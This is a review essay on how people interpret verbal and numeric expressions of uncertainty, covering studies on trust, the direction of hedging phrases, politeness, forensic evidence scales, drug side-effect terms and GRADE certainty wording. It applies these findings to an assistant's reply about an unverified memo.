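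Several studies have found that people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Some organizations argue that readers lack the mathematical skill to use numbers. That skill does matter, but it matters for keys too. In both Wintle's experiment and Mandel and Irwin's, less numerate people agreed less with the official ranges, with correlations of about 0.2. Readers using a key have to understand percentages and also remember which word goes with which range.

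A better objection is that numbers can also be ambiguous. "30%" can mean exactly 30%, about 30%, at least 30% or at most 30%. Readers also differ over which part of a range is most probable, and tend to favour the part that suits their politics. Giving a best estimate with the range reduces this problem. "About 33%, and probably between 25% and 40%" is longer than "unlikely", but leaves the job-seeker much less to guess.

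Writers may also want to protect their credibility. Earlier research suggested that forecasters keep more credibility after a mistake if they gave a number. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found this only when an event the forecaster had called improbable happened. When the improbable event did not happen, forecasters who had used words looked more credible. For events called probable, the format made no difference. Credibility is therefore a poor reason to choose either format, since writers can't know in advance whether the event will happen.

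Experienced professionals also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) describes a survey in which 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave "likely" values ranging from 8% to 64%. Their average of 48% was close to the public's 50%.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Writers may still worry that expressing doubt will make readers stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with statistics about the present in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was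 some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range had no statistically significant effect on either. A second experiment confirmed the results for trust in the figure, but this time the sentence did not significantly lower trust in the writers.

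Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in its source. A sentence that only acknowledged uncertainty lowered trust in both. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, also reports that words tend to lower trust more than ranges do, but describes the effect of words as relatively small.

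Some of that loss of trust was reasonable. Readers who saw the unemployment range could tell that the estimate was unlikely to be off by more than 5%. "Somewhat higher or lower" could have meant 5% or 50%, so readers who saw only those words had good reason to trust the number less, but they couldn't know how much less. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", and halved or doubled the numerical range. None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain readers thought the number was.

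Given that finding, a general caveat such as "There is some uncertainty about this report" may make readers discount a well-sourced report far more than the writer intended. A caveat about a worthless memo is meant to make readers distrust it, but none of these experiments included a source that deserved distrust.

### From the chance of an event to the worth of a document

Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a number or claim, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. They tested only direct uncertainty. The experiments on keys likewise covered the likelihood of events and claims, not how much weight a document deserved. An assistant that says "this memo may not be reliable" is expressing indirect uncertainty, so this evidence applies to it only by analogy.

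Adding a number to that sentence would not be enough. "This memo may not be reliable (30%)" could mean a 30% chance that the author is trustworthy, that the report is true, or that the memo is misleading. Budescu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot nights and cold days than in one about a sea-level difference of several metres. The researchers suspect that the event's vagueness affected how people read the word, although the two events also differed in other ways. They advise writers to define the event before giving its probability.

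For the memo, that means giving the chance that the plant will close, ideally both before and after taking the memo into account. Wintle's design would be a good way to test such a reply. Researchers could show everybody the same memo with different replies, then ask how likely the plant is to close and whether they would take the job. The second question matters because a reader can copy a number from the screen without using it to decide.

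## Experiments on what doubt words suggest beyond a probability

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. In 1999, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told people about Marianne, a patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help her said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Both phrases stood for a chance of about 30% to 35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. A translation key that made everybody read both phrases as 33% would probably not have removed this difference.

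### Direction

The two phrases differ in direction, which is whether a phrase draws attention to something being true or to it not being true. "Some possibility" makes people think of the treatment working, and "quite uncertain" makes them think of it failing. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on nearly 40 years of this research, Teigen (2025) compares the difference to the drawing in which people see either a vase or two faces, but never both at once.

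Whether a phrase points toward or away from an event is separate from the level of probability it suggests. Teigen told people about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group learned that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them said the first forecaster was more right, even though most of the first group thought that forecaster had the lower probability in mind.

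Teigen and Brun identified a phrase's direction by asking people to complete sentences containing it. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because...", people give reasons for a rise, such as growing demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because...", they give reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People agree much more about a phrase's direction than about the number it stands for. The exceptions are mostly phrases such as "a small probability", where the noun points one way and the adjective the other. Percentages are also ambiguous. When people explained why a team had a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success only about half the time.

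Most negative phrases also stand for low probabilities, so a phrase's direction and level often go together. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (2003) found that the curve showing which probabilities fit a phrase also predicts how people will complete a sentence containing it. It found only limited support for Teigen and Brun's idea that strong modifiers intensify a phrase's direction. The two phrases in the migraine experiment stood for about the same chance, so the experiment is more informative about direction than a comparison of "likely" with "doubtful" would be.

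Direction also affects how people combine opinions. When two advisers call an event "rather likely", some listeners conclude that it is "quite likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) attributes this to the phrases' direction, not their level. When both advisers say that an event is "not completely certain", people think it less likely than after hearing one of them, even though the phrase suggests a fairly high chance. This could mislead a job-seeker who has two independent memos about the plant. The second memo should make them more worried, but if an assistant attaches a negative phrase to each memo, they may end up less worried than after the first.

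A phrase's direction can hint at how the writer's opinion has changed. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert found that speakers who had raised their estimate from 30% to 60% tended to call the event "probable", while those who had lowered it from 90% to 60% tended to call it "not certain". So if the memo has raised the writer's estimate of the chance of closure from 20% to 33%, "there is some chance that the plant will close" is a better choice than "it is doubtful that the plant will close". The second phrase suggests that the writer used to think closure was more likely.

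### Negative wording

Kent worried that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would understate it, and recent work by Juanchich and colleagues supports him. According to Teigen, they showed that people tend to disregard low-probability events that a writer calls "unlikely". They suggest using a positive phrase instead, such as "there is a low probability that the plant will close", to keep readers' attention on the event.

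Negative phrases may also be less precise. Smithson and colleagues re-analysed the 2009 experiment on climate reports and found that readers agreed less about the negative phrases than the positive ones, and gave them estimates closer to the middle of the scale. Some of those sentences contained double negatives, which may explain part of the difference. Bryant and Norman found in 1980 that people assigned "not certain" probabilities ranging from 5% to 70%. But negation does not always cause confusion, since Wark's intelligence analysts agreed far more closely on "probably not" than on "possibly".

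The assistant could tell the job-seeker "There is some chance that this memo is genuine" or "It is doubtful that this memo is genuine". Both sentences could describe a 30% probability that the memo is genuine. If the migraine result carries over, the first will encourage the job-seeker to ring the plant and ask, and the second will encourage them to forget about the memo. However, the experiments on advice and forecasts used short invented stories in which the participants had nothing at stake. Somebody deciding whether to move house for a job has more reason to look past the wording, so the choice of sentence may well make less difference to them.

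### Dates and amounts

Direction concerns events that either happen or don't. Teigen, Juanchich and colleagues found a different problem with uncertain amounts. They showed people a chart of what a highway project might cost and asked whether a cost between $100 million and $110 million, in the middle of the chart, was likely. Although the chart showed only a 16% chance of a cost in that range, 79% of participants said yes. Few called the costs at either end likely, even though each end also had a 16% chance. People apparently use "likely" for typical values, whatever their probability.

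"Possible" and "can", by contrast, suggest extreme values. Teigen told a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten $100 prizes and one $1,000 prize. When asked to complete "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", 80% wrote $1,000. They then gave the same answer for "it is almost impossible to win...". In a similar experiment, people who had seen how long a sample of computer batteries lasted used "can last" for times that few of the batteries reached.

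Teigen argues that translation keys therefore fail for amounts. The memo has this problem because it names a month. If June is the most probable month for a closure, many people would call a June closure "likely" even at 16%, which is "very unlikely" under Directive 203. The assistant would do better to answer a question about timing with a probability for each period that matters to the job-seeker, such as before and after May.

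Stressing certainty can also make a claim less believable. Participants found the plain statement that Jack has two cars more believable than the statement that it is *certain* he has two cars. Teigen suggests that mentioning certainty implies that somebody has disputed the claim, or presents a fact as a judgment. An assistant that has proof that a memo is fake may therefore persuade more readers with "This memo is fake" than with "It is certain that this memo is fake".

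### Doubt or tact?

People also hedge to be polite. Someone who says "you might be misinformed" may be quite sure that the other person is wrong. Sociologists and linguists use the word "face" for the public self-esteem that people try to protect in themselves and others. Criticism, disagreement and bad news can damage it. In a study of conversations among American English speakers, Youmans counted 787 probability terms per 20,000 words and judged that 39% of them served to protect face.

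Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), used this to explain why people read a hedge as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness, which was about as common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully.

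| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Average best-fitting probability if they thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Average best-fitting probability if they thought the doctor was tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Average best-fitting probability overall | 59% | 67% |

The overall difference of 8 points comes almost entirely from the first row. If only 17% of participants had attributed "possible deafness" to tact, its average would have been about 58%, close to the average for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the averages were 57% and 56%.

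This fits the theory well but doesn't prove that the politeness reading causes the higher numbers. Participants gave the numbers first and explained the doctor's motive afterwards, so some may have given deafness a high number out of worry and then chosen tact as the explanation. The researchers also excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. The 8-point effect is small compared with the disagreement between readers, whose best-fitting probabilities had a standard deviation of more than 30 points for each condition.

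Readers are sometimes right to interpret a hedge as tact. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes research in which speakers hedged more when talking to somebody of higher status or about serious consequences. A patient whose doctor is hedging out of tact is right to assume a higher probability than the doctor's words suggest. But the patient will misunderstand if the doctor is unsure and the patient assumes tact, or the reverse. It is hard to say how often this happens because, as *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out, almost all earlier research looked only at hearers.

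This matters more when the doubted evidence belongs to the reader. The job-seeker chose to paste the memo and may already believe it, so doubting the memo also questions their judgment. In an earlier study, *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people took "possibly" and "probably" to mean higher probabilities when the words softened a criticism or an imposition. "Your memo is possibly a fake" could sound like a polite way of saying that it is a fake, and the job-seeker may throw away evidence that the assistant merely couldn't check. But if the assistant says "possibly" about an obvious forgery to spare the job-seeker's feelings, a job-seeker who takes the word literally will trust the memo too much.

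A better wording for real uncertainty would be "I can't tell whether this memo is real, because it is unsigned and I have nothing to compare it with." Giving the reason should make the doubt harder to mistake for tact, but nobody has shown that it does. The deafness experiment also used a vignette, with a human doctor as the speaker, and readers may not expect the same tact from a machine.

### Forensic scales

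Forensic scientists have standardized their words for the strength of evidence more than most professions have. When they compare, say, a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's, many guidelines tell them to report a likelihood ratio for the suspect, rather than somebody else, having left the print. Those who lack the data to calculate one often use a scale of phrases, each of which stands for a band of ratios. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on European guidelines. The last column shows how each band would change a 20% chance that the plant will close.

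| Likelihood ratio | Wording | Chance of closure, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | no support for either hypothesis | 11–33% |
| 2 to 10 | weak support | 33–71% |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support | 71–96% |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support | 96–99.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support | 99.6–99.96% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong support | above 99.96% |
| 1,000,000 or more | extremely strong support | above 99.999% |

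These bands suit DNA profiles, which can produce ratios in the millions, but they work badly for a job-seeker. Evidence labelled "weak support" could more than triple the chance of closure, and evidence labelled "no support" could raise it past their 30% cutoff. The bands are also arbitrary, and other forensic scales use different words and numbers.

Many experiments on these scales, unlike the surveys of hedges, ask people for a probability both before and after they see the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the *effective* likelihood ratio, which measures how much the evidence changed a person's mind, whatever the expert said.

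### When "weak support" lowers belief

Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, had students and online workers read a summary of a theft trial that included an expert's testimony. In the first experiment, with 494 people, the testimony pointed weakly, moderately or strongly towards guilt, and the expert gave its strength as either a number or a phrase. For the weak testimony, these were a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and "weak or limited" support. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, people who saw this number became slightly more convinced of the defendant's guilt, as they should have, but people who saw the phrase became less convinced.

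Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. It appeared again in a second experiment, with 411 people, when the evidence pointed to guilt. But when the expert offered weak support for the defendant's innocence, the typical participant did not treat it as evidence of guilt. The word "weak" therefore doesn't always lead people to treat evidence as support for the other side.

Martire's group later repeated the work with 404 people and a burglary trial. Morrison and colleagues give the share of people who took the evidence the wrong way in each format:

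| How the expert expressed the strength of the evidence | Share who reversed it |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

The 13% for numbers and the small shares of reversed answers in later experiments by other groups probably include some people who weren't paying attention. Even so, the phrase alone did far worse. Showing the whole scale presumably helped because people could see that "weak or limited" still counted toward guilt.

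Among the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, only those by Martire's group tested the phrase "weak or limited". Other researchers used phrases for stronger evidence, such as "moderately strong", so their studies neither replicate nor contradict the large effect for words. In *Calibrating the perceived strength of evidence of forensic testimony statements*, Busey and Klutzke asked members of the public and fingerprint examiners to sort each scale's statements into the correct order before placing them by strength. This method measures well how far apart the statements seem, but it would probably hide the weak evidence effect because participants see the alternatives before judging strength.

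### Faint praise

Harris, Corner and Hahn offer an explanation for why support can count against a claim. Suppose a mathematics teacher writes a university reference for a pupil, James, and says only that he is punctual. Punctuality is a good quality, but a teacher who thought James was good at mathematics would surely have mentioned it, so the reader learns more from the omission than from the praise.

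*Damned by Faint Praise* (2009) treats the teacher's silence about mathematics as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. A well-informed teacher who wants to help James is more likely to stay silent if James is bad at mathematics, so the ratio is below 1 and the silence counts against him. Someone who knows nothing about James's mathematics would stay silent either way, so the ratio is about 1.

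To test this, the researchers gave 95 students a fictional university application from James and asked how strongly they thought he should get a place. The students then read that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Their ratings fell when this remark came from his mathematics teacher, but did not change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. If the teacher had already praised James's mathematical ability, the same remark raised the ratings.

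The pattern fits the theory, but some of the evidence is weak. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. All but four of the 62 students who read only the weak remark also thought that silence was more likely if James was a poor mathematician. That includes nearly everyone who read the tutor's reference, so the theory should have predicted at least a small drop in that group too. The predictions from students' own probabilities correlated at 0.43 with their ratings, which is respectable for a model that the researchers did not fit to the data.

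In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested a similar idea with a game instead of a story. Five hidden sticks were each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wanted to convince a judge that their average length was above 5 inches, and the other that it was below. Each contestant could see all the sticks and show the judge one. A 6-inch stick is weak evidence that the average is above 5 inches, but a contestant arguing for that would presumably have shown a 9-inch stick if there had been one.

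The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect each contestant to show, then played the judge. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, where 50 was neutral, so evidence meant to support that side had lowered their belief in it. The others averaged 50.1 and seem to have given the evidence no weight. The game is more realistic than a vignette in that people judged evidence they could see. But it involved no doubt words, and the researchers measured people's expectations instead of changing them.

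Expectations could also explain why Martire's participants treated weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence but didn't make the same reversal with weak evidence of innocence. People expect a prosecutor to bring a strong case, so "weak or limited support" suggests that no better evidence exists. They may not expect as much from the defence, which doesn't have to prove anything.

The theory does not easily explain why the phrase did so much worse than the number 4.5, since the expert left out the same things in both cases. Possibly 4.5 sounds stronger than "weak". The phrase may also point readers in a negative direction because, like "a small probability", it combines a positive noun with an adjective that draws attention to how little there is. Or some people may confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of guilt, and so take "weak support for guilt" to mean that the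 defendant is probably innocent. We can't tell from the available experiments how much each of these contributes.

### Weak support for closure

The assistant could describe a memo with a likelihood ratio of 2 by saying, "This memo gives weak support to the idea that the plant will close." The job-seeker should then raise their estimate of the chance of closure from 20% to 33%. But they may wonder why the assistant mentioned nothing stronger. Suppose they think the assistant would have found and mentioned stronger evidence 60% of the time if the plant were closing, and 5% of the time if it were not. Hearing no stronger evidence then has a probability of 40% if the plant is closing and 95% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.42. Multiplying this by the memo's ratio of 2 gives about 0.84, which lowers the chance of closure from 20% to 17%.

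That would be a sensible conclusion if the assistant had searched thoroughly. If it had looked only at the memo, the job-seeker could infer nothing from its silence about other evidence, and their estimate should be 33%. The assistant can prevent the mistake by adding, "I have not looked for any other evidence about the plant." Some readers may still reverse the phrase for other reasons.

Replacing the phrase with a likelihood ratio creates a different problem. An assistant might say that a memo like this is twice as likely to appear if the plant is closing as if it is not. Some readers will take this to mean that the plant is twice as likely to close as to stay open (a 67% chance of closing), a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, people watched videoed testimony, which is closer to a trial than the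 written summaries used in most of this research. Among those whose answers could reveal the fallacy, 17% seemed to commit it, and 13% did so even after the expert had explained what likelihood ratios mean.

The explanation also did little to help people use the ratio correctly. Excluding people who started at even odds, only 7 of the 232 who heard it changed their odds by the right amount, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. Most people changed their odds too little, as in nearly all of these studies. Given a ratio of a million, the typical person often multiplies their odds by less than 10.

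The kind of evidence also affects how people interpret a statement of its strength. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 online participants identical statements of strength for a DNA match and a shoeprint match, and the participants gave the DNA more weight. A reader who thinks little of unsigned memos may likewise discount the strength the assistant assigns to one.

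Morrison and colleagues also describe a wording that keeps the form of a likelihood ratio without numbers. For the memo, it would be: "A page like this is slightly more likely to turn up if the plant is closing than if it is not." This makes clear which side the memo favours without using the word "weak". None of the studies they reviewed had tested this wording.

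## Clinical trials of words for risk and for weak evidence

Doctors and drug regulators have to express two kinds of doubt. A medicine's leaflet has to state how often it causes a headache, and a summary of research has to state how far readers can trust the studies of the medicine. Writers typically use "common" and "rare" for the first, and "probably" and "may" for the second. Researchers have tested both kinds of wording in randomised trials, in which chance decides who reads which version. The trials provide clear support for using numbers to express frequencies. The results for describing the quality of studies, which is closer to the memo's problem, are weaker and partly contradictory.

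### Side effects that are "common"

In 1998, the European Commission recommended five terms for the frequency of side effects. *Words or Numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Büchter, Fechtelpeter and others (not the 2025 experiment with the same title), lists the frequency bands for these terms.

| Term | Share of patients affected | Out of 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| very common | 10% or more | 1,000 or more |
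| common | 1% to under 10% | 100 to 999 |
| uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 10 to 99 |
| rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 1 to 9 |
| very rare | under 0.01% | fewer than 1 |

These bands are far below what people usually take the words to mean. Even the lowest averages in surveys of the general public were 34% for "common" and 7% for "rare".

*Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reported four studies with more than 750 people, in which verbal descriptions led people to grossly overestimate risk. In *Communicating risk of medication side effects* (2003), Berry, Knapp and Raynor asked nearly 500 members of the public to imagine that a doctor had prescribed them a medicine. In all three age groups, people who read that a side effect was "very common" thought it considerably more likely than people who read a comparable number. The wording also affected how severe they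 thought the side effect was and whether they intended to take the medicine. In a second experiment, on "common" and "rare", only 7 of 180 participants gave an estimate inside the official band. Berry and colleagues urged the authorities to suspend use of the terms.

Those participants were imagining an illness, but another trial involved 120 people who were taking statins after a heart attack or heart surgery. Each was told about one side effect of their own medicine. The true risks were 2.5% for constipation and 0.04% for pancreatitis. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, patients who read that constipation was "common" put the risk at 34% on average, and those who read the number put it at 8%. Patients who read that pancreatitis was "rare" put the risk at 18% on average, and those who read the number put it at 2%.

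A survey lacks the second group in each pair, so it can't show how much of an error is due to the word. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, a national survey in England, asked people how many patients in 10,000 would get a side effect that a leaflet called, for example, "common". If such a survey found an average estimate of 34% for a risk of 2.5%, the error would be about 32 points. But the statin patients who saw the number also overestimated the risk, by about 6 points, so the word would account for only about 26.

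People who had just read the right number still overestimated it, and the reason is unclear. Mistakes were widespread. In the trials that reported accuracy, only between 9% and 50% of those who saw a number gave the correct probability. A few very high answers can also raise the average a lot when the true figure is tiny. If one patient in 25 answered 50% for pancreatitis and everybody else answered correctly, the average would be 2%. Some people may also have thought their personal risk was higher than average, an explanation suggested in the meta-analysis.

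The meta-analysis pooled ten trials. The last column of the table shows how much more willing people were to take the medicine if they saw a number, with willingness measured on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Term | Extra risk people estimated if they saw the word | Extra willingness if they saw the number |
|---|---|---|
| very common | 32 percentage points | 1.45 |
| common | 35 percentage points | 0.90 |
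| uncommon | 11 percentage points | no data |
| rare | 10 percentage points | 0.39 |

The trials of "very common" differed a good deal, so 32 points is only a rough figure. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, using similar leaflets and questions. The direction of the result is hard to doubt, though, because the difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 19 comparisons. People who saw numbers were also slightly more satisfied with the information.

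The greater willingness to take the medicine was probably an improvement here, because the people who saw numbers estimated the risk more accurately, and even they overestimated it. Greater willingness isn't always an improvement, since some people should refuse a medicine.

### Newer trials and the official advice

In 2023, *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* reported a trial of 939 American adults, who read about side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

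| Side effect | Average estimate with the word "common" | Average estimate with a number |
|---|---|---|
| fever | 41% (29) | 15% (15) |
| headache | 45% (29) | 41% (17) |
| fatigue | 50% (30) | 45% (18) |

Readers who saw the word "common" gave much the same estimate for all three side effects, while readers who saw the numbers knew that fever was much less likely than the other two. The word had little effect on the average estimate for headache and fatigue, which seem to have affected roughly four in ten people, but it led readers to greatly overestimate the risk of fever. Even for headache, where the two groups' averages were nearly equal, estimates varied much more among readers of the word than among readers of the number.

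People come much closer to the official bands when they start from the number. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, a 2010 study, participants saw a frequency and chose one of the five European terms for it. For a risk of 1 in 40, about half chose "common", which is correct. For 1 in 200, 45% also chose "common", although the official term is "uncommon". Many people will therefore call a risk of 0.5% "common", yet people who read "common" on a leaflet take it to mean a risk of 34% or more. Unlike patients reading a single sentence, the participants had a list of all five terms and could see that it had to cover risks as small as 1 in 20,000. A writer who starts from the number may find "common" a natural choice and not realize how large a risk it will suggest to readers.

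Regulators have responded by adding numbers to the words. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on leaflets includes a format that combines the two, and UK regulators have also recommended one. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) set out to evaluate the UK format in *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*. Combining words with numbers is better than using words alone. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (2020) found two studies in which people expected more, and worse, side effects from words alone than from words with numbers.

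It is less clear whether to keep the word alongside the number. Two studies in that review compared the combined format with numbers alone; one had mixed results and the other found no difference. One trial in the 2014 meta-analysis suggested that the word partly cancels the benefit of the number, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. In the experiments on translation keys, adding a word to a number was mostly harmless but did not help either.

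The choice between an exact frequency and a band may matter more. A band such as "1% to 10%" leaves the patient to guess whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%. The 2026 review describes a trial in which 134 people read about four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates than bands for two of the four side effects and for the overall risk. If a writer knows that 3 patients in 100 get a headache, giving that figure is better than giving a band.

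### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

A leaflet can give a frequency only if somebody has measured it well. Many medical organizations rate the evidence for such figures with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty here means how confident one can be that the studies' estimate is close to the true effect.

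Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain how reviewers choose a level. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low, because the people who chose a treatment may differ from those who didn't. Reviewers then look for five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** for example, many patients dropped out, or those measuring the results knew who had received the treatment.
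- **Inconsistency:** the studies had very different results, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results may have stayed in a drawer.

Each problem usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. Reviewers can also raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

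Certainty is separate from the size of an effect. A review of compression stockings on long flights found high-certainty evidence that they cut the risk of symptomless blood clots from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The stockings also reduced swelling by a seemingly large 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the certainty was low because nobody had validated the scale and the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn stockings.

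GRADE is more demanding than the confidence levels of intelligence analysts, because reviewers have to say which problems lowered the rating. But each GRADE rating applies to the whole body of studies on one outcome. If a user pastes the abstract of a single study, an assistant can point out that the study was small, but it can't work out a GRADE level without finding the other studies.

### A sentence for every rating

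Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, turn the ratings into sentences. The reviewer first picks a level of certainty, then decides how large the effect is, and reads off the wording. These are some of the options for a treatment X that reduces a symptom:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | X results in a large reduction | X reduces the symptom | X does not reduce the symptom |
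| moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces the symptom | X probably does not reduce the symptom |
| low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce the symptom | X may not reduce the symptom |
| very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

In this translation key, the verb and its object give the size of the effect, and "probably" or "may" gives the certainty. Reviewers who use it have to state both, which is an improvement on phrases such as "limited evidence". Nearly everyone Santesso and colleagues surveyed agreed with the principle of stating both.

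The survey was a weaker test of the words. Of its 110 respondents, 72% were specialists in the methods of reviews or guidelines and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. They rated each sentence as unacceptable, acceptable or ideal, so the survey measured experts' preferences rather than patients' understanding. The researchers had decided to revise any statement that more than 40% found unacceptable. For low certainty, 57% rejected "suggests" and 50% rejected "appears". The researchers dropped "appears", partly because some thought it sounded supernatural, but kept "the evidence suggests" in the final list. They also kept "may", although respondents complained that it could mean "may or may not".

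These hedges reach many people. *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* examined 4,360 summaries that Cochrane published for the public between 1995 and 2019, and found that 80% had no conclusive message. In Cochrane's current guidance, *Reporting the review*, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues tell authors to keep caveats and conclusions consistent between the full review and its summaries. That is sensible, but it makes public understanding of the caveats more important.

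### Labels that readers notice

The simplest way to convey certainty is to print the rating. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19, which gave the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. In the first experiment, 949 Americans saw this graphic with a line rating the quality (or certainty) of the evidence as high or low, then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

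| | "Low" | "High" | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.11 | 4.74 | 0.39 |
| How effective eye protection seemed | 4.16 | 4.64 | 0.27 |
| Intention to wear it in busy places | 3.47 | 3.85 | 0.18 |

It made no difference to these answers whether the graphic used the word "quality" or "certainty", although people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

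A second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version that did not mention the quality of the evidence. Trust averaged 4.07 with the "low" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.68 with the "high" label. The results for effectiveness had the same pattern. This time, the labels had no significant effect on intentions.

The safer conclusion from Schneider and colleagues' results is that people are misled when poor evidence has no quality label. Their own conclusion, that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality, is a little too strong. The difference between "high" and no label was not significant, but the unlabelled version scored only about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The safer conclusion is also the more important one for an assistant that passes on a weak study without comment.

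The trial shows that the "low" label moved readers in a reasonable direction. But it is hard to say whether a fall of half a point on a seven-point scale was the right amount, because that depends on what they already believed about eye protection.

### Sentences that readers do not notice

A German trial tested sentences much like those in the GRADE table, with far less encouraging results. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, asked people to imagine that they had tinnitus and had tried several treatments without success. Each then read one of eight summaries of research on a fictitious drug, Oroxil. The summaries gave the same numbers for the drug's effect but described the evidence differently. The table shows how some of the 1,588 people who answered the main question judged the drug.

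| What the summary said about the evidence | "Benefit proven" | "Possible benefit" | "Benefit unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus | 15% | 52% | 28% |
| Studies indicate that it may reduce tinnitus | 11% | 51% | 29% |
| The same, and more research is needed | 10% | 53% | 28% |
| It may, but the company has not published all its studies | 12% | 51% | 31% |
| It may, but few people took part | 8% | 52% | 31% |
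| It may, but with both of the last two problems | 9% | 56% | 29% |
| It may, but with both problems, and all participants had worked in noisy places | 6% | 47% | 37% |

Neither changing "show" and "can" to "indicate" and "may" nor the choice of reason for doubt had a statistically significant effect. People who learned that the company was holding back studies were no less likely to consider the benefit proven than those who learned only that more research was needed. People who learned of three problems considered the drug less effective than those who learned of two, but the difference was barely significant, and they did not consider it less effective than those who learned of one. Readers' intention to take the drug ranged only from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale.

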